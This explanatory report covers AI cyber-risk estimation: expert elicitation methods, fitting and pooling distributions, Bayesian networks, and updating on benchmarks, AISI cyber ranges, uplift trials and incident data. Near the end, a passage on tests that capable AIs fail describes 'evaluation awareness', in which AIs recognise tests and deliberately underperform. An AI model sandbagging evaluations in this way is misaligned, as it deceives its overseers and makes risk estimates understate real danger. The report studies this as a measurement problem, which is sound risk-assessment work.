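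An expert could avoid a low accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrow ranges. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a study for the World Health Organization, explains that an expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and that experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. Accuracy scores vary much more than informativeness scores, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

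### Which procedure does best?

The largest body of evidence concerns Cooke's method. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. It sets the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tests them on the other 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

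Cooke is assessing his own method here, and he scores it by the product of accuracy and informativeness, which the weights also reward. Performance weighting scored higher overall because it produced narrower ranges. Its average score for statistical accuracy was slightly worse than that of equal weighting (0.43 against 0.54). Someone worried about rare disasters might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weighting gives.

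The paper also compares single best predictions. The usual approach, averaging the experts' middle values, produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted distributions. Cooke and colleagues describe this as a 65% reduction in error, but going from 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction. Combining whole distributions with equal weights already reduces error by about 32%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions, which doesn't require seed questions.

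Few studies compare methods in which experts negotiate an answer with methods that calculate one. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compares those two methods and equal weighting in an elicitation for a clinical trial. In a thesis with a case study of a new test for motor neurone disease, Williams reports that SHELF and Cooke's classical method did best, and that every way of combining experts did better than picking one at random. The evidence for IDEA is favourable but mostly indirect. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by people who helped develop IDEA, reports accurate predictions of which research findings would replicate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies.

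None of these studies was about AI risk, where it would be hard to write good seed questions. An organiser could ask about last year's ransomware payments, but an expert who knows those figures may still be bad at judging how much an AI would help an attacker. Jiang and colleagues have the same difficulty with rare diseases and choose IDEA mainly for practical reasons, since it needs no seed questions and experts can take part remotely. They also admit that the procedures' accuracy can't be compared without data to check the answers against. SaferAI also uses IDEA, with equal weights, but nobody knows which procedure is most accurate for AI risk.

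### From four answers to a distribution

A sampling program needs a full distribution, so the analyst has to fit a curve to each expert's answers. For a probability, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and can lean either way. Its density at p is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

and its mean is α / (α + β).

In the example network, a capable AI's attack has a 0.40 chance of succeeding against weak defences. If an expert gives that as her best estimate and is 85% confident that the value lies between 0.2 and 0.6, a beta distribution with α = 5 and β = 7 fits her judgement well. It peaks at 0.4, with 5% of its probability below 0.2 and 10% above 0.6. If she were only 72% confident in the same range, a flatter curve with α = 3 and β = 4 would fit.

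We can also read the two parameters as imaginary data. If we started from a flat curve and saw four attacks succeed and six fail, we would get exactly the curve with α = 5 and β = 7. The expert's answer therefore carries as much weight as ten observed attacks. Telling her this is a useful check, since she may feel she knows more than that, or a good deal less.

Quantities such as the number of attackers have no natural upper limit. For these, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with its peak at the most likely value m. Its mean is

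(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert estimates that there will be at least 100 attempted attacks in a year, at most 1,000, and most likely 200. If we treat her extremes as absolute limits, the mean is (100 + 4 × 200 + 1,000) / 6, or about 317. The actual number has roughly a three in four chance of exceeding her "most likely" value, because the distribution peaks near the bottom of the range and has a long tail above it.

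An earlier example multiplied 200 attempts by a 6% success rate and a loss of $2 million per success to get $24 million. If 200 is only the most likely number of attempts, and the mean is 1.58 times as large, the expected loss is $38 million. The error grows with the number of such factors. With three independent ones, multiplying the most likely values gives about a quarter of the expected loss.

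The expert's confidence matters too. If she is only 80% sure that the number lies between 100 and 1,000, the curve has to extend beyond both ends. A curve from 0 to 2,200 that peaks at 200 fits her judgement, and its mean is 500. The expected loss is then $60 million, two and a half times the original figure, although her lowest, highest and most likely values haven't changed. Murray and colleagues adjust the end points in this way. An analyst who puts the expert's three numbers straight into the PERT formula assumes she was 100% confident.

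### Combining experts who disagree

If one expert gives an attack a 1% chance of success and another gives it 50%, the arithmetic mean is 25.5%. An analyst can instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1. This is √(1/99 × 1), or about 0.1, which is a probability of 9.1%. The arithmetic mean therefore gives a risk estimate almost three times as high.

The arithmetic mean is right if one expert has understood the situation, the other hasn't, and we can't tell which. The risk is then equally likely to be 1% or 50%, so we should expect 25.5% of such attacks to succeed. The arithmetic mean also suits decisions that depend on expected losses, because a low estimate from one expert can't cancel out a high estimate from the other. If the lower estimate dropped from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 9%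 to 1%. If the lower estimate were zero, the geometric mean would be zero too.

The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts have roughly the same evidence and each has misjudged the odds by some factor, because a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate then cancel out. It also gives the same result whether the analyst pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both experts agree that a test result multiplies the odds of success by ten. Their estimates rise to 9.2% and 90.9%, and the geometric mean of those odds gives 50%. Applying the same factor to the odds for the pooled 9.1% also gives 50%. The arithmetic mean gives 50% if the analyst updates the experts' estimates separately and then averages them, but 77% if the analyst averages first and then updates.

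I would want to know why the experts in this example differ before choosing a formula. A gap between 1% and 50% is more likely to come from the experts understanding the attack differently than from noise, which is a reason to use the arithmetic mean.

The simplest way to combine experts' ranges is to average their low, middle and high values separately. According to Jiang and colleagues, the IDEA protocol recommends this, although the evidence on how well it works is mixed. Cooke and colleagues call it a "rather severe mistake". In their example, one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Mixing the two distributions instead keeps both possibilities. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, the average of their middle values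 was 533, while the middle value of the mixed distribution was close to the true figure of 200.

Murray and colleagues also mix distributions, taking all the factors in each simulation draw from one expert. This preserves some shared doubts and keeps together answers that only make sense as a set. Suppose one expert counts even clumsy attempts and expects 1,000 a year with a 1% success rate, while another counts only serious attempts and expects 20 a year with a 50% success rate. Both expect 10 successful attacks a year. If the program draws each factor from a separately chosen expert, a quarter of the draws will combine 1,000 attempts with a 50% success rate, and the average will rise to about 130, far more than either expert expects. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an average of 10, but it requires every expert to answer every question.

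### The pilot study with Cybench

The first published attempt to do this with an AI benchmark was small. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which a criminal group breaks into a large American company by sending targeted phishing emails. It estimates the probability of only one step, in which the group develops and deploys malware. The experts were asked to assume that the group had completed the earlier steps and had full access to the AI model. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated the probability without AI at 25%.

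The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises taken from competitions. Each has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed to solve it. The researchers chose five exercises relevant to malware, with first solve times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the group was to succeed if that was the hardest exercise the AI could solve.

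The researchers invited twenty experts from government, universities, think tanks and research labs, and eleven accepted. Two of those couldn't attend, and two more left after the first hour. The researchers also discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The workshop was online, lasted two hours and followed the IDEA protocol, with the experts split into two groups. For each exercise, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a first estimate, five minutes for discussion, and two and a half minutes to give a final answer.

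The paper says that seven experts answered every question. Its appendix, however, lists seven experts for the two easiest exercises and only five for the other three. These are the averages of the final answers listed there:

| Hardest exercise the AI can solve | Human time | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
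| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to the estimates and concluded that the AI models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They also concluded that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The first result is now out of date because it applies to those older models. The second assumes a level of ability, so readers who trust it can still apply it to newer models.

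The average for the hardest exercise, 58%, is difficult to interpret because no expert gave an answer near it. The three remaining experts in group A said 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in group B both said 38%. The average also depends on how many people in each group stayed to the end. Averaging the two groups instead of the five people gives 55%.

The groups disagreed about what the exercises measure. Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skill, so an AI that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that a competition exercise is an isolated puzzle, whereas real malware has to work in an environment where many problems interact. It also thought that few criminals know how to use an AI model effectively. Both arguments are reasonable, and running more exercises of the same type wouldn't settle which is right.

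The discussions probably also made the members of each group think more alike. On the fourth exercise, one member of group A moved from 40% to 55% after hearing colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. A member of group B wrote that, because of the discussion, they thought more about whether an exercise resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. The five final answers may therefore contain little more information than two independent ones. But one person's answer to the easiest exercise fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion, which may be the kind of correction IDEA is meant to produce.

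Several features of the design could have affected the results. The exercises came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Presenting the exercises in random order would have avoided this. Solve time was also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Group A's average estimate fell slightly between the second exercise and the third, although the third took people three times as long. One expert explained that the third exercise was more tedious than creative. The experts also wanted to know how good the victim's defences were, how long the gang had, and whether the AI could solve each exercise every time or only once, and they ended up making different assumptions about these. They gave single probabilities without ranges, so the spread in the results shows how far they disagreed but not how unsure each of them was.

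The later methodology fixes some of these problems. Experts answer the four IDEA questions and have longer to do so, and "can solve" is defined as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. The disagreement between the groups is harder to fix. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies because they leave experts with less to infer. These studies measure how much better people do at a realistic task with AI help than without it.

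### Language models as experts

A risk model can have dozens of factors, each of which needs an estimate at about five levels of AI ability. Murray and colleagues say that a single model can require up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question, so they also use a language model as an estimator. The language model first analyses what an AI would need to be able to do to solve a given benchmark task, then estimates the factor while playing one of five fictional cybersecurity specialists. The program averages the five estimates.

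When they compared this estimator with the experts in the pilot, its answers and reasoning were close to those of one of the two groups. Its estimates of uplift from two benchmarks of similar skills also differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. That shows consistency, which isn't the same as accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake twice. The five specialists are also less diverse than five people, because they all come from one model with one set of training data. (SaferAI later compared simulated experts with nine human ones on a model of ransomware attacks.)

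Evidence that language models can forecast had improved by 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in July an AI model matched superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark. In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models estimate the risk of catastrophe without breaking it into steps.

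Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on a general index of AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

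The institute also asked a panel of human experts similar questions in May and June 2026. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Event | Date | AIRO, September 2026 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| | by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| | by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
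| | by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The AI models' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are about two to three times as high as the experts'. The models also disagree with each other, giving probabilities from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra) for an AI catastrophe by 2050. Only two companies made the four models, so even close agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between four unrelated forecasters.

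The results on ForecastBench don't show which of these numbers to believe, because a benchmark can only score questions that have been resolved, and questions about 2050 won't be resolved for decades. Forecasts of very rare events are hard to check even over short periods. AIRO puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months at 0.01%. Suppose we could collect 1,000 unrelated questions about events that rare. If 0.01% was right, there would be a 90% chance that none of the events happened. If the true figure was ten times as high, there would still be a 37% chance that none happened, so a forecaster's estimates could all be too low by a factor of ten without the record showing it.

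### Direct and decomposed forecasts

A direct forecast has advantages over a network. It covers every route to the outcome, including those missing from the network, and it needs no assumptions about which steps are independent. It also avoids compounding errors across a chain of steps. If an expert overestimates the probability of each of five steps by 20%, the product is about two and a half times too high. A direct forecast is also quick enough to repeat every week for many outcomes and dates.

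The disadvantage of a direct forecast is that it has no separate parts to examine. In a network, if one expert gives 38% for the malware step and another gives 70%, they can argue about whether hacking exercises resemble real attacks, and someone can run a study to find out. AIRO's models produce explanations with their forecasts, but these don't show how much each point of disagreement contributes to the gap between 1.5% and 7.5%. A developer also can't add a new safeguard to a direct forecast and recalculate, so she has to ask the forecaster again and trust the new answer.

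AIRO asks some conditional questions. Each model forecasts the top score on the capability index six months ahead, then estimates the risk assuming the score is higher or lower than expected. If the score reaches the 75th percentile of the model's forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42. This factor is useful for updating the estimate after observing a high score. But we can't use it to work out how much the risk would fall if a regulator intervened to hold capabilities down, because a high score might also be a sign of a faster race between companies.

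An analyst can also use the two approaches to check each other. The probability of a given level of damage from one attack route can't be higher than the probability from all routes together. If the network gives 2% for one route and a direct forecast gives 1% for all routes, at least one of the figures is wrong, and the analyst can search the network's tables for an estimate she no longer believes.

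## How do evaluation results change the estimate?

A developer can have test results for a new AI within days, long before anyone can count the attacks made with it. To use these results, a modeller has to connect the test score to the rest of the network. She can treat the score as a direct influence on each risk factor, or as a noisy effect of an ability that nobody can observe directly. Her choice determines which probabilities someone has to supply.

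### Score as root, score as effect

Murray and colleagues make the evaluation score a root node in their cyberattack models. They fix it at the value the AI achieved, and experts estimate each risk factor at each level of the score, as in the pilot study with Cybench. In the example network, capability is a hidden node instead, and the table for E contains the test's error rates (10% false failures and 20% false passes).

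The two designs can give the same answers. If we remove C from the example and draw an arrow from E straight to S, the table for S has to contain these averages:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| The AI passed | 0.298 | 0.073 |
| The AI failed | 0.115 | 0.024 |

The chance of serious harm is still 9.3% after a pass and 3.5% after a failure. But an expert would have to work out 0.298 in her head. This is an average over all AIs that pass, 66% of which are highly capable, so she has to judge both how many passes are false and how dangerous a capable AI is. If she assumes that every AI that passes is highly capable, she will say 0.40, and nothing in the network will show that she ignored false passes.

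In exchange, the root design requires no prior for capability and no error rates, and its questions refer to something people can observe, such as an AI that solves a particular exercise. The hidden design requires both, and they can't be determined from scores alone. In the example, the 41% pass rate fits a world where 30% of AIs are capable and pass 90% of the time, but it fits equally well if 50% are capable and pass 62% of the time, with the same false-pass rate. One test gives one observed frequency for three unknowns. Three tests whose results are related only through capability give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which is enough in principle, though it would take results from a great many AIs.

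In the thresholds paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest updating experts' tables with data by expectation maximisation, which can handle hidden nodes. The method starts with the experts' tables and calculates how likely each AI is to be capable, given its results. It then re-estimates the tables as if those probabilities were counts, and repeats both steps until the tables stop changing. When several sets of tables fit the data equally well, as in the example, the result depends on the experts' original tables.

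### More than one benchmark

If six yes/no benchmarks are roots, and S depends on all of them and on the state of the defences, the table for S needs 128 numbers. Many of these would be for combinations that hardly ever occur, such as an AI that solves the hardest exercises on one benchmark and none on a similar one. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by tying each risk factor to a single benchmark. But then a second benchmark's score can't correct an error in the first score, or replace that score when it is missing.

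If capability is a hidden variable in the network, each extra yes/no test adds only two numbers, its error rates, but there is a danger of counting the same evidence twice. With the error rates above and independent errors, the probability that an AI is capable is 66% after one pass, 90% after two and 97.5% after three. If the later tests are near copies of the first, the probability should stay at 66%.

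When two tests share a source of error, passing the second can slightly lower the probability that an AI is capable. Suppose less capable AIs pass only when the questions have leaked into their training data, and that if one test leaked, so did the other. A capable AI still fails each test one time in ten, independently, while an AI that has memorised the answers never fails. The probability that the AI is capable is then 66% after one pass and 63% after two. To calculate this correctly, the modeller needs a node for the leak with arrows to both tests.

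### Adding trial data to an expert's estimate

A test with repeated runs produces a count of successes, which can update an expert's beta distribution directly. The rule is

Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + successes, β + failures).

Suppose an expert's curve for one step of an attack is Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 0.20, and an AI completes that step in 6 of 10 runs. The new curve is Beta(8, 12), with a mean of 0.40.

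The new mean is a weighted average of the expert's 0.20 and the observed 0.60. The expert's weight is α + β, here 10, called the prior's equivalent sample size. The ten runs have the same total weight, so the new mean is halfway between the two values. Counting imaginary trials from a flat curve, as in the previous section, gives 8 instead of 10 because the flat curve itself has a weight of two.

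Jackson and colleagues propose setting this weight from the expert's confidence in her own estimate. This method is simple, but the more overconfident an expert is, the more data it takes to correct her estimate.

The calculation above treats the test as a sample of real attacks. If the test is only a proxy, the analyst can give its data less weight. At a weight of 30%, the 6 successes and 4 failures count as 1.8 and 1.2, the curve becomes Beta(3.8, 9.2), and the mean is 0.29. Statisticians call this a power prior because the method raises the probability of the data to the power 0.3 before combining it with the prior.

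The 30% is also a judgement. Estimating it from data would require both test results and real outcomes for the same kind of attack, and such pairs are rare. An analyst who picks the discount after seeing the results can get any mean between 0.20 and 0.40, so it would be better for the experts to set the discount beforehand.

A fixed percentage has another weakness, because a laboratory can rerun a test as often as it likes. If the AI keeps succeeding 60% of the time, the means are:

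| Runs | Counted in full | Counted at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

With enough runs, the discount hardly matters, even though the test is no more like a real attack than before. Capping the total weight of the test data would prevent this, as would adding a separate node for the gap between test and reality. For example, a 60% success rate in the test means odds of 1.5 to 1. If the odds of success are ten times lower against a real target, an attack succeeds 13% of the time. If experts think the odds could be anywhere from 3 to 30 times lower, the success rate lies between 5% and 33%, and only evidence about real targets can narrow that range.

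### Small samples from simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AIs on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In a range called The Last Ones, an attack on a company network takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

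AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results in May for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same AI. The checkpoint finished 6 of 10 runs. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no AI had solved before, in 3 of 10 runs.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results on a harder range, Zero Energy. Both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one more run cut short by an unrelated fault (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

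Starting from a flat curve, these results give the following 95% intervals for the success rate:

| AI | Range | Runs finished | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 61% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 99.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 75% to 99.8% |

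The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap a good deal. There is about a 90% chance that the newer one has the higher success rate, so the results are good evidence of improvement but leave its size uncertain. With only ten attempts, a single run can change the estimate a lot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported 2 of 10 on The Last Ones for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while AISI's post in May gave 3 of 10. The extra success raises the observed success rate by half, but only moves the interval from 6–52% to 11–61%.

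Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. Murray and colleagues' standard for "can solve" is a true success rate above 90%. After 12 successes in 12 runs, the probability of meeting that standard is about 75%, and it takes 28 successes in a row to raise it to 95%. More runs are affordable, at a median cost of $168 per solve for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI has also released a program called optstop that continues an evaluation where the uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise enough. Stopping early biases the raw success rate, but the beta calculation above remains valid as long as the decision to stop depends only on the results so far.

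If a network has a node for each stage of an attack, knowing where a run fails is more useful than knowing the share of runs that finish. The April checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Three runs completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. A modeller who knew where each of those seven stopped could update the nodes for those stages and leave the others unchanged.

She would also have to decide which table cells the results belong in. The Last Ones starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. Zero Energy was meant to start outside the network, but a configuration mistake let the AIs reach internal systems from the start, though without any login details. Both results are therefore evidence about taking over a network after getting in, and someone still has to estimate the chance of getting in.

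In the example network, it isn't clear whether Zero Energy counts as having weak or strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists hardened services, encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on each machine. But no security team was watching, and AISI had switched off one of the Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Splitting D into one node for how well the systems are protected and another for whether anybody responds to alarms would solve this. The Last Ones would then inform the cell for weak protection and no response, and Zero Energy would inform the cell for strong protection and no response. Neither provides evidence about a network with a competent security team, the case that matters most for a well-defended target.

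### A randomised trial with beginners

A range shows what an AI can do by itself. Most misuse scenarios involve people using the AI, so an uplift trial is closer to what the modeller needs. Researchers randomly assign access to the AI, so the result estimates the effect of giving people access, written P(success given do(access)) in the second section.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants, all beginners, were asked to complete a laboratory workflow made up of several tasks. Of the 77 with AI help, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

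There were too few successes to estimate the AI's effect precisely. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 2.8, so the AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or nearly tripled it. A modeller would be wrong to conclude from this result that the AI gave no uplift.

Pooling the individual tasks gives more information. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If we treat the logarithm of this factor as a bell curve, there is about an 85% chance that the AI helped and a 13% chance that it at least doubled success.

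We can combine this estimate with an expert's in the same way as the counts above. Suppose an expert expected AI to double success on a task, with a 95% interval from 1 to 4. We average her estimate with the trial's on a logarithmic scale, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The result is a factor of about 1.6, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.6, so the trial lowers both her estimate and the upper end of her range.

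Applying the factor to every step in a chain is much riskier. A factor of 1.4 at each of three steps would multiply overall success by 2.7, which is only just inside the interval from the main outcome, so the trial gives little support for it. If the same uncertain factor applies to every step, the interval for three steps runs from 0.4 to 18.

The trial also shows a weakness in estimates based on benchmarks. Hong and colleagues note that leading AIs already beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting experiments. Such tests don't measure whether a beginner can get a useful answer from the AI or apply it in the lab. A network with an arrow from a biology benchmark to a beginner's success needs a node in between for whether the beginner can do both.

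The trial can't provide an estimate for people with training or for AIs released since mid-2025. In either case, its results are proxy data and should be given less weight.

### Tests that capable AIs fail

Evaluations establish only a lower bound on what an AI can do, as Jackson and colleagues point out. An AI that fails to solve a problem might have succeeded with more time or better tools.

AISI limits each attempt at its narrower cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that an AI reads and writes, so that it can compare AIs over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within this limit, but solved the sixth on every attempt only without the limit. On the ranges, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, but the AIs were still improving when they reached that limit, and a real attacker may be willing to pay for more tokens.

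Suppose weak testing raises a capable AI's failure rate in the example network from 10% to 50%. After a failure, the probability that the AI is capable is then

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.21

instead of 0.05, and the probability of serious harm is 0.050 instead of 0.035. Before the test it was 0.0585. So a failed test now removes about a seventh of the estimated risk, where the original table implied two-fifths.

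If capable AIs passed only 20% of the time, as often as less capable ones, the test result would not change the estimate. If they passed less often than that, a failure would raise the probability of harm, because an AI that failed would be more likely than average to be capable. With a 10% pass rate for capable AIs, a failure would raise the probability to 0.061.

Such a low pass rate could arise if AIs can tell that they are being tested and deliberately underperform. Experts raised this concern, called evaluation awareness, at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe in their paper on open problems. The concern doesn't come with a rate to put in a table, so a modeller has to try several. For example, the 50% failure rate above would arise if four in nine capable AIs recognised the test and failed on purpose, while the rest passed 90% of the time.

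Additional tests don't help much when a capable AI may be failing them deliberately. If its failures were independent, a second failed test would lower the probability of harm from 5.0% to 4.4%. If an AI that recognises one test recognises them all, a second failure raises the probability slightly, to 5.2%, because an AI that deliberately failed the first test would also fail the second, whereas a less capable AI would sometimes pass by luck.

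The same problem may affect the estimators. Jackson and colleagues warn that when a language model takes the expert's place, the estimate comes from the same kind of system as the one being assessed. They worry that the model's answers may become biased as models get better at recognising evaluations.

When a test establishes only a minimum level of capability, the modeller can update the estimate without error rates by ruling out the lower levels and keeping the probabilities of the rest in their original proportions. If the prior probabilities of low, medium and high capability are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a result that proves at least medium capability changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Treating the result as "medium" would ignore the 40% chance that capability is high. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing its December results as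 "a floor, not a ceiling", so this method suits them.

### Tests that every new AI passes

A benchmark is saturated when the best AIs solve nearly all of it. A pass then shows that an AI is above a certain level, but doesn't distinguish between AIs above that level. If a capable AI and an extremely capable AI would both pass 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the probability that the AI is capable and the probability that it is extremely capable by 0.95, so their ratio doesn't change.

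If the benchmark score is a root node, the risk estimate stops changing once AIs solve the whole benchmark. That is the highest level, so every more capable AI gets the same risk that experts assigned to that level. The experts' answers for the top level are also hard to interpret, because one expert may have imagined an AI that only just solves the last exercise and another an AI far more capable than that.

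Measuring the length of tasks an AI can complete, instead of the share it solves, leaves more room to record improvement among the most capable AIs. AISI estimates an 80% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best AIs had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The next two AIs it reported on were well above that trend.

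This measure depends on having tasks that are long enough. AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit, so the results put no firm upper bound on its horizon. AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. A modeller can still enter the result as a minimum.

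New tests can also saturate almost immediately. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no AI released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, yet it failed Zero Energy every time. Zero Energy therefore separates GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but the pass rate can't be used to rank those successors.

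Speed and cost can still change the estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours at a median cost of $429 per solve. These figures affect a different part of the network, the number of attempts. The probability of success may be the same for both, but an attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra.

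### Incident reports

Incidents are direct evidence of harm, so the harm doesn't have to be inferred from test results, but nobody sees every incident. In the thresholds paper, Jackson and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. The case shows that every step of such an attack can succeed. It doesn't give a success rate, because the number of organisations that he or others attacked without success is unknown.

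For yearly counts, the equivalent of the beta rule uses a gamma distribution, a curve for quantities that can't be negative. If the prior is worth k incidents over t years, and reports cover a share r of the incidents in one year, the updated yearly rate is

(k + number of reports) / (t + r)

Suppose an expert's prior is 12 successful attacks a year and is worth a third of a year of data (k = 4, t = 1/3). Twenty reports in one year then give an estimated rate of 18 attacks a year if victims report every attack, 29 if they report half, and 41 if they report a quarter. The reporting share matters more here than the expert's prior, and it can change from year to year. If reports double, attacks may have doubled, or a new law may only have made companies disclose them. A network can include this uncertainty with a hidden node for the true number of attacks, a node for the reporting share, and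 arrows from both to the number of reports.

Jackson and colleagues report that the experts at the workshop raised further problems with these records. Damage estimates for similar events vary widely between sources. The usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI helped to exploit them. Security companies, which publish many of the reports, may exaggerate the threats their products address.

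Uplift is becoming harder to estimate from incidents because, as criminals use AI for ordinary work, there will be fewer attacks without AI to provide a baseline. Jackson and colleagues expect modellers will eventually have to recruit participants for uplift studies to recover that baseline.

Old incident records lose value in any case. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget. A modeller who agrees can give older incidents less weight, as with proxy tests. In the prior above, weighting the 100 incidents from five earlier years at 10% would make them equivalent to 10 incidents over half a year, so this year's reports would outweigh them.

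## What did the nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack find?

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine Bayesian networks, each estimating the yearly damage from one kind of cyberattack with and without AI. In seven of the nine, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. It was generally higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task on two hacking benchmarks. The researchers call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Most of the estimates of what AI adds came from a language model playing five cybersecurity specialists. Nine human experts who made the same estimates for one scenario expected AI to add far more.

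### The nine scenarios

| | Attacker | Target | Attack | Estimated damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lone amateur | Small firms and regional banks | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher |
| 2 | One to three criminals | Small organisations with valuable data | Data theft using bought passwords, then extortion | Higher |
| 3 | One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
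| 4 | Gang of about ten | Banks, shops and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Higher |
| 5 | Gang of about ten | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| 6 | Gang of about ten | Large companies | Ransomware | Lower |
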